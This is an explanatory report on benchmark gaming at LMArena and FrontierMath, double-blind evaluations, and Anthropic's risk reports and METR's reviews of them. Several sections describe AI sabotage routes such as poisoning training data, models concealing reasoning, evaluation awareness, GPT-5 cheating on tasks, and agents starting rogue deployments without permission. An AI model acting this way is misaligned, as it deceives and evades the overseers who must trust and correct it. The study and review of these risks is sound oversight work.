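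LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder (2025) noted that its answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). But Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* observed that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. So the announcement was literally accurate, but many readers would have assumed that the score described the model they could download.

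### Testing many variants in private

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena let companies enter unreleased models under code names, see their scores, and publish only the model they chose to release.

To count these models, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company. Models can be wrong about their origins, so the counts are approximate. Google had 10 private variants, while academic laboratories had none. Meta tested another 16 on LMArena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

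Eight of the 13 authors, including Shivalika Singh, worked for Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on LMArena. They disclosed this and said their experience submitting models had prompted the study. They were independent of LMArena but had an interest in the result.

They also submitted models of their own, including two identical copies of one model, without telling LMArena that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena's error margin for each identical copy was roughly 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap between them is unremarkable. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model is about twice its standard error, which suggests that those versions really did differ.

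### Why the best of 27 scores too high

Suppose a company tests 27 variants, each with a true score of 1300. Different visitors vote on each one, so every measured score is 1300 plus a random error. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 10 points, each variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least 1320. The chance that all 27 fall short is 0.9772²⁷, or about 54%, so the chance that at least one reaches 1320 is about 46%.

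The expected score of the best variant is:

true score + e(n) × standard error

Here e(n) is the average of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of the 27 should therefore score about 1320, although it is no better than the other 26. In the Cohere team's tests, other models scored about four points apart, so an extra 20 points could raise a model about five places.

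More votes reduce the standard error, which is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes when the models are evenly matched and there are no ties.

| Votes for each variant | Standard error | Expected excess of the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 points | 40 points |
| 1,200 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 4,800 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 30,000 | 2 points | 4 points |

Scoring the winner only on new votes works better, because it removes the bias completely, however many variants the company tried. If the company releases the winner and visitors cast another 1,200 votes, those votes alone will give a score of 1300 on average. Pooling them with the original 1,200 votes would still give about 1310.

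If the variants really differ, some of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the errors. The winner will score about 28 points above the average variant, and on average about half of that lead will remain in a new test. So private testing can help a company choose a better model while also inflating that model's score.

### LMArena's reply and new rules

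LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company could test as many variants as LMArena's system had room for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including image models, since the start of 2025. LMArena argued that helping companies identify their best models was good.

LMArena estimated that testing 50 variants would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as fresh votes arrived. The formula above gives about 14 points, so this estimate is plausible. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures were inconsistent. Their summary of findings gives about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread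 of scores arbitrarily, which is a fair criticism because the gain is proportional to the spread.

LMArena's objection to the test of identical copies is weaker. It said, correctly, that the difference between the copies' scores was within the expected statistical noise, but a company that publishes only its highest score takes advantage of that noise.

The researchers wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a small number of private variants, for example three at a time. LMArena did neither. In May 2025 it said that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model had received 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025 it extended the label to every model tested anonymously before release and renamed it "preliminary", according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label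 now stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but LMArena gives no fixed number.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants privately and withdraw them. It doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants a company tried, so readers can't calculate the likely bias. The policy does address what happened with Llama 4. To get a leaderboard score before a model's full release, a company must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

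The policy also doesn't say that Arena discards votes cast before a model's release. If 1,200 pre-release votes gave a model 20 extra points and Arena added 2,000 new votes, the model would still have about 7.5 extra points. Arena can calculate scores from recent votes alone, as it did in July 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards, though the changelog doesn't give a reason.

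### Unequal access to voters' prompts

A company whose model is in a battle can usually see the visitor's prompt, which helps it learn what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data on LMArena and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Companies gained more data by entering more variants, and LMArena also showed some models far more often than others. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

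LMArena also complained that the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

To find out whether the data help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model with the same settings. The copies got 0%, 30% and 70% of their training data from LMArena battles. The researchers compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from the ArenaHard benchmark, using an OpenAI model as the judge.

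| Share of training data from LMArena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge didn't improve. LMArena answered that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters, so the result doesn't show how a model would score on LMArena itself. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate closely with LMArena's (98.6%), but that correlation might not hold for models trained on LMArena's prompts. The experiment is good evidence that the data help a model answer LMArena's kind of question, and weaker evidence about how much they would raise its rank on the leaderboard. Some questions also recur, which would help a company that has last month's prompts. Of the December 2024 prompts that Cohere received, 7.3% appeared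 again word for word in January.

The questions LMArena's visitors ask also change over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that has left the site keeps a score based on an older mix of questions, and its old battles still affect other models' scores. The researchers found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though LMArena listed only 47 as retired. LMArena agreed to keep a public list of all the models it retires.

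### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

Epoch AI, a research institute, announced FrontierMath in November 2024, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch kept nearly all of the problems private so that developers couldn't train on them. It had the mathematicians sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email or use common online editing tools.

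On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, while most rival models solved about 2%. The same day, Epoch revealed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. In January, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who contributed hadn't known this, and that neither organisation had said publicly whether OpenAI could see the problems.

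Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would receive only the questions for those 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. The agreement allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only some of them and didn't name the company. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in a reply to the post, writing that "our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work".

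Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Several commenters asked for a written agreement, but one of the mathematicians doubted that this would help, since outsiders would struggle to check whether OpenAI had kept to it. Others pointed out that a developer can select for success on FrontierMath without training on the problems, by testing many experimental models on them and continuing with whichever scores best. Companies can do something similar on LMArena. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's score was legitimate but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it without an independent test.

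The 50 problems offer a partial check, because a model that does much better on the other problems may have benefited from OpenAI's access to the solutions. But with only 50 problems, a model that can solve 25% of such problems could easily score anywhere from about 13% to 37% by chance, so only a large advantage would be detectable.

### Two scores for o3

On 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released o3, Epoch published its own result of about 10%. There are several innocent explanations for the difference:

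- OpenAI had tested an early version of o3 in December, and the released model was different.
- The December version could use more computing power on each problem. Candid.Technology quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, who said at the time that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings".
- OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, which is the software that lets a model run code and try again.
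- The benchmark had changed. OpenAI's figure may have come from an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

The change in the problems probably can't explain the whole gap. Suppose the newer set consisted of the original 180 problems and 110 new ones. If o3 had solved 25% of the old problems and none of the new ones, it would still have scored 16%. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, which is about four times its standard error. The model version, computing power or scaffold must therefore account for some of it.

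OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, according to an article carried by BusinessGhana. The announcement emphasised the higher figure, which showed what an expensive setup could achieve, but customers needed to know how the product would perform.

OpenAI and Epoch also reported different scores for OpenAI's smaller o3-mini model. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when it could use the programming language Python. Epoch's test gave 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch again suggested that the scaffold, computing power or problems might have differed, and said that it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods. A developer could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its scaffold, computing budget and list of problems, none of which would reveal how it built the model.

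FrontierMath is still in use. Since an update in 2026, it has had 338 problems, 12 of them public. Epoch AI now states alongside the results that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

### When the test and the model are both secret

Evaluators have good reason to keep their questions private. Xu and colleagues (2024) studied 31 models and found strong evidence that about half had been trained on benchmark questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends test sets with strict access controls, run by organisations outside the leading laboratories. But private questions make the evaluator harder to check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper on such evaluators, discusses the risks of hiding parts of the evaluation from the public.

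Private questions may not always make scores more useful. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers and 51 groups of customers. Keeping the questions and their weighting private narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation relies on many invented quantities, and the researchers offer it only as a source of hypotheses.

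Test questions are hard to keep private when the model being tested is proprietary. If the evaluator sends its questions through the developer's online service, the developer's computers receive them in readable form. The developer can promise not to store them, but the evaluator must trust that promise. The evaluator could instead run the model on its own computers, but few developers would hand over the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

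### A double-blind test

In November 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, described a way to keep both secrets. It uses a secure enclave, which is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The test works as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. Whoever rents it can switch it off but has no other special powers.
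2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software that is running. Each side checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the software it expects.
3. If their programs need to work closely together, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model or the questions to practise on.
4. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads its questions and scoring code.
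5. Each side inspects the other's code. Either can black out sensitive parts, but the enclave confirms that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data outside.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them, and shuts down.

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from Google DeepMind. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, tested it with questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark, choosing ones that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content. An earlier trial, in 2024, used only the old, openly available GPT-2 model and five rows of a dataset. The new pilot showed that the method can work with a proprietary model and a private benchmark. Trask and colleagues didn't publish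 the model's scores, so the pilot provides no evidence about how safe Gemini is.

The evaluators also had to trust Google more than the full method intends. An enclave protects its users only if the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company don't collude against them. In the pilot, Google owned the model, supplied the cloud computers and ran the service that verified the chip's signed report. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code that ran Gemini or confine it to the approved list, because some of it was proprietary and rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much work. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its published code to check that the fingerprint matched. The paper discloses all these gaps, though half of its 30 authors worked at Google.

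Even a perfect enclave wouldn't stop a developer from choosing which scores to publish. A company could run 27 variants through double-blind tests and announce only the best result, unless the evaluator had the right to publish them all. It could also submit a different model from the one it releases, as Meta did on LMArena. To rule that out, someone would have to confirm that the weights in the enclave matched those of the model customers use.

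The pilot ran on one chip, but the largest models need many linked chips. The team's next step is to extend the method to those models. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work. Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

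## Anthropic's risk reports: a developer's safety case under review

Benchmarks measure how capable a model is, but not whether it could sabotage its own developer or help someone build a weapon. Developers cover these dangers in separate published reports, which they write themselves. Anthropic has let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, read unpublished versions of several of its reports and publish criticism of them. METR has generally agreed with Anthropic's conclusions, but not always with the arguments for them.

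### How safety tests differ from accuracy studies

A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, normally published with the model. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are and why. It is a kind of safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three dangers: misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend), the automation of research, and the development of chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment argument rests on eight main claims, and the section includes a review of it by Claude, the model family being assessed.

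Researchers could check Epic's sepsis alert against patients who had sepsis. There is no comparable set of AI catastrophes, so a risk report can't give a sensitivity or a positive predictive value. The developer instead tests for abilities and habits that a dangerous model would need, such as hiding its reasoning, and argues from the results that a catastrophe is unlikely. The developer also decides which abilities to test, how hard the tests are and which results are worrying. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere, a problem called evaluation awareness.

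A developer that finds a high risk may have to delay a product or pay for more safeguards, so it has an incentive to conclude that the risk is low. Concern for its reputation and laws such as California's SB 53 discourage it from making false statements, but a report without false statements can still be badly argued.

### The 2025 pilot report

Anthropic published its first report of this kind in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described it as practice for possible duties under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. It considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Nine routes seemed possible, including poisoning the training data of a future model and planting hidden weaknesses in code. The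 report put the overall risk at very low but not negligible, for three main reasons:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the full report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from the company's tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. It then tried to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

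Opus 4 writes out its reasoning before answering, and Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on this text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outsider with only the public report would have had no reason to ask. The correction matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down while still having them, which would make its written reasoning look more innocent than its behaviour.

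Anthropic removed fairly little from the public version, mainly details of how it filters data, trains models and changes them between generations. It said these details could help people misuse the models or were commercially sensitive. METR agreed and thought the redactions were a reasonable balance, but it asked Anthropic to summarise one important omission, the evidence that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than an earlier model. The final report says that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much the effective computing power used in training had grown, but METR could not directly verify it.

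METR agreed that the sabotage risk was very low. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one lists 9 and 3, largely because Anthropic had fixed many of them. The three significant issues that remained were:

- Opus 4 might have learned to keep misaligned aims out of its written reasoning, without ever planning to do so.
- It might recognise tests without mentioning this in its reasoning, so good behaviour in tests proved less than Anthropic suggested.
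- Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

METR accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. That reason becomes weaker with every more capable model.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the evidence from public use

Anthropic wrote another sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) received a version with five passages that were not in the public one, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

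Its main disagreement concerned Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests for unwanted behaviour. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about, and there could be more that nobody had found.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the danger would cause a visible incident. If the chance were 50% each week, five weeks without an incident would happen only about 3% of the time, so they would be strong evidence against a danger that frequent. If the chance were 5%, five such weeks would happen about 77% of the time and would be only weak evidence. The evidence also comes too late to help a developer decide whether to release the model.

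### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's broader risk report of February 2026 covered automated research and development. The fear is that AI able to do research without people could improve AI itself, or advance other dangerous fields, faster than anyone could respond. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from this cause was very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating such work.

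Most of Anthropic's tests for this ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the survey couldn't support Anthropic's conclusion.

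The most serious problem was the choice of answers, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both tick this box, so the answer doesn't distinguish between them. All 16 employees could have ticked it while believing that the model had a substantial chance of passing the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

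METR regarded both the sample size and the framing of the survey as minor issues. In the survey's title, Anthropic mentioned the safety level it was trying to rule in or out, and in the introduction it told employees that their answers would be one of the main inputs to that decision. In the table containing the crucial question, it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". This wording could have encouraged employees to understate what the model could do.

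Five employees initially chose higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up on only one kind of answer can bias a survey even if every conversation is fair.

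Suppose that 4 of the 16 think the model will pass the threshold, 12 do not, and a quarter of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. The first count of people who expect it to pass is then six, including three by mistake. If the company questions only those six, those three correct their answers and the count falls to three, which is one too low because nobody questions the person who ticked the low box by mistake. Questioning all 16 would have given the correct count of four.

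Anthropic also miscounted when it reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue. Anthropic was expected to correct the statement, so METR wrote a second review without that criticism, but it published both and recommended the original.

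METR doubted that employees could judge such questions well in any case. In its own randomised trial in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. The trial suggests that neither high nor low answers are very reliable. It doesn't suggest that Anthropic's survey understated the risk, because the same error would lead employees to overrate AI.

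A better survey would still have left a gap in the argument, because AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers. Suppose people spend 20% of their time deciding what to investigate and 80% doing the work. If AI made the work ten times faster, a project would take 28% of the original time, so research would go about 3.6 times as fast. A shortage of computing power could reduce the gain. Anthropic's test for full automation would not detect the change, because people would still be making every major decision.

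METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied substantially on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field during months of public use. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report to go on.

Mahajan came to a similar view of a later model, Claude Opus 5. He accepted Anthropic's conclusions about its biological risk but called the reasoning deeply flawed. The model had matched or beaten the more restricted Mythos 5 on nearly every automated benchmark, and Anthropic had skipped studies with human participants because it lacked time. Anthropic relied instead on a general impression that Opus 5 was weaker.

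The review of the February report also shows how quickly these documents go out of date. METR began the review on 6 March and sent Anthropic its final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report also described an internal model, apparently more powerful than any Anthropic had released, that the company didn't plan to sell.

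Anthropic also admitted in the report that, for eleven months, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not been running on conversations with contractors, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts. Anthropic's incentive to look safe evidently didn't stop it from disclosing this embarrassing failure.

The new section on automated research paid close attention to how much AI was speeding up the work, which the February section had not done. Under its current policy, Anthropic reaches a threshold if a model could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI helps to double the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that doubling means achieving in one year what would otherwise take two. For the doubling to count, AI must plausibly account for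 a substantial part of the increase, rather than extra staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In its public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

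The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it had the same fault as the survey's lowest answer, because "less than 2" covers everything from a slight improvement to a near doubling. If the estimate's error were normally distributed with a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 5% for an estimate of 1.5 and 46% for an estimate of 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would lower the 46% somewhat, but readers of the public report couldn't tell whether the estimate was 1.5 or 1.97.

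METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR disagreed about the threshold meant to give early warning, and thought the models had plausibly already crossed it. These judgements are compatible, since an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger is high.

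Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold by July, Zinner reports, so the disagreement wasn't simply between the two organisations. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, though it believed AI had been important in keeping up the faster pace since then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote separately, concluded in November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). She relied on Anthropic's policy and on METR's later assessment inside the company. Anthropic redacted from that assessment most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

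METR examined the August report's misalignment section less thoroughly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". When the August report came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could request an external review but had not done so. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he also complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections in several places without changing its conclusions.

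### Anthropic's reasons and its change of position

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, responded on X to METR's November findings. According to Brinsa, he agreed with many of them and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

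That is a good reason to withhold training methods and internal measurements, but a weaker one for writing "less than 2" when the central estimate was nearly 2. A rival might learn from the more precise figure that using AI for research is worthwhile, but the public report had already called the gain significant.

Anthropic changed its position within days, in documents for its planned public share sale. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had. Zinner, who compared the three versions, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

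The November decision doesn't establish that METR was right about July. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that this model had probably not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The dates also don't show that METR's review prompted the decision, since METR published the review on 5 November, three days after Anthropic told investors that the threshold might be imminent.

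Deciding in advance makes sense for an early warning, because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research that caused it. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Once the threshold is met, the company's policy calls for recording critical development work and using AI to watch for security threats from both employees and AI systems. Anthropic says it is still working out the implications and will publish more.

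### What other developers publish

Many faults in Anthropic's risk reports are publicly known, partly because METR has read the reports closely. Reviewers can't dispute an argument about risk that a company hasn't published, so judging companies by the number of criticisms they receive would reward secrecy.

OpenAI publishes system cards for most of its major models, though in April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without one, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI also let METR test GPT-5 before release and answered an assurance checklist similar to the one Anthropic later completed. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident in the test results. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning indicated that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, but also found many cases of cheating.

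That kind of review may be getting harder. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports concerns that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is more difficult to monitor for misaligned behaviour. If a model's reasoning becomes less readable, its developer and anyone reviewing the safety case lose a major source of evidence.

Google publishes model cards, though those for Gemini 2.5 came late. xAI has disclosed less. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one the next month, after researchers at rival laboratories criticised the omission.

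An outside evaluator can also write the risk assessment itself, which makes companies easier to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents used inside AI companies might start operating without permission. It lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants, but not xAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. Under this arrangement the evaluator makes the argument, but much of the evidence still comes from the developer.

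Employees can see more than any reviewer, and some have left in protest. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned the month before over fears that AI could cause human extinction. Robinson's criticism deserves some weight because he knew how OpenAI produced its reports, but it doesn't identify a false statement in any of them. Checking OpenAI's reply would require the kind of access to internal records that METR had at Anthropic.

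## Outside evaluators: who decides what they see and publish

METR could find fault with Anthropic's unpublished risk reports because Anthropic let METR read them. The University of Michigan's researchers needed nobody's permission to test Epic's sepsis alert on their own patients, and ProPublica got the COMPAS scores through a public records law. No outsider has a comparable route to an AI laboratory's unreleased models or internal records. An outside evaluator, meaning an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's claims about it, therefore has to negotiate. How independent it is depends on who holds six powers:

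- choosing the evaluator
- paying for the work
- granting access to models, records and staff
- setting the scope, meaning the questions and the methods
- redacting non-public information from a report
- approving publication.

A company can give up some of these and keep others. For example, a company that can't block a report may still be able to delete evidence from it, and an evaluator that takes no money from a company may still rely on its goodwill for access.

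### The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026

In its Frontier Risk Report, METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted evidence from February and March 2026 into means, motive and opportunity. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected that to change substantially within months.

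Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their full written reasoning, along with private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Some previous agreements had required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval. This time the companies received a draft a week before publication, but METR did not need their approval to publish, and it made only minor edits in response.

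METR openly acknowledged the arrangement's weaknesses. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information. If every company with an embarrassing result had left, the report would have covered only the others, and readers would not have known that any were missing. In the end, four companies stayed even though the conclusion was fairly unflattering, but it described the industry as a whole, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them.

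The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so there may be other changes it didn't mention. It admitted that the need for good relations with companies had affected its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Leaving out a claim that is hard to defend is ordinary caution, but an evaluator that expects to need the company's help again has an incentive to judge unflattering claims that way.

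### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's next large assessment examined a single company in much more depth. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and published the results on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

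Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling its access "unprecedented". The access included forecasts of how a future model would score. Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa notes. In this respect METR had less access than in the spring, when it tested the companies' internal models directly.

| Power | Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Assessment inside Anthropic, November 2026 |
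|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator | METR ran the pilot; each company decided whether to join and stay | Anthropic agreed to admit METR |
| Paying | METR's donors; companies gave free tokens | METR's donors; Anthropic gave free tokens |
| Granting access | Each company | Anthropic, which could refuse requests |
| Setting the scope | METR, with an eye to its relations with companies | METR, which controlled its methods and conclusions |
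| Redacting | Each company, for its own information | Anthropic, for any non-public information |
| Approving publication | METR | METR, though Anthropic could remove evidence |

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

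The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

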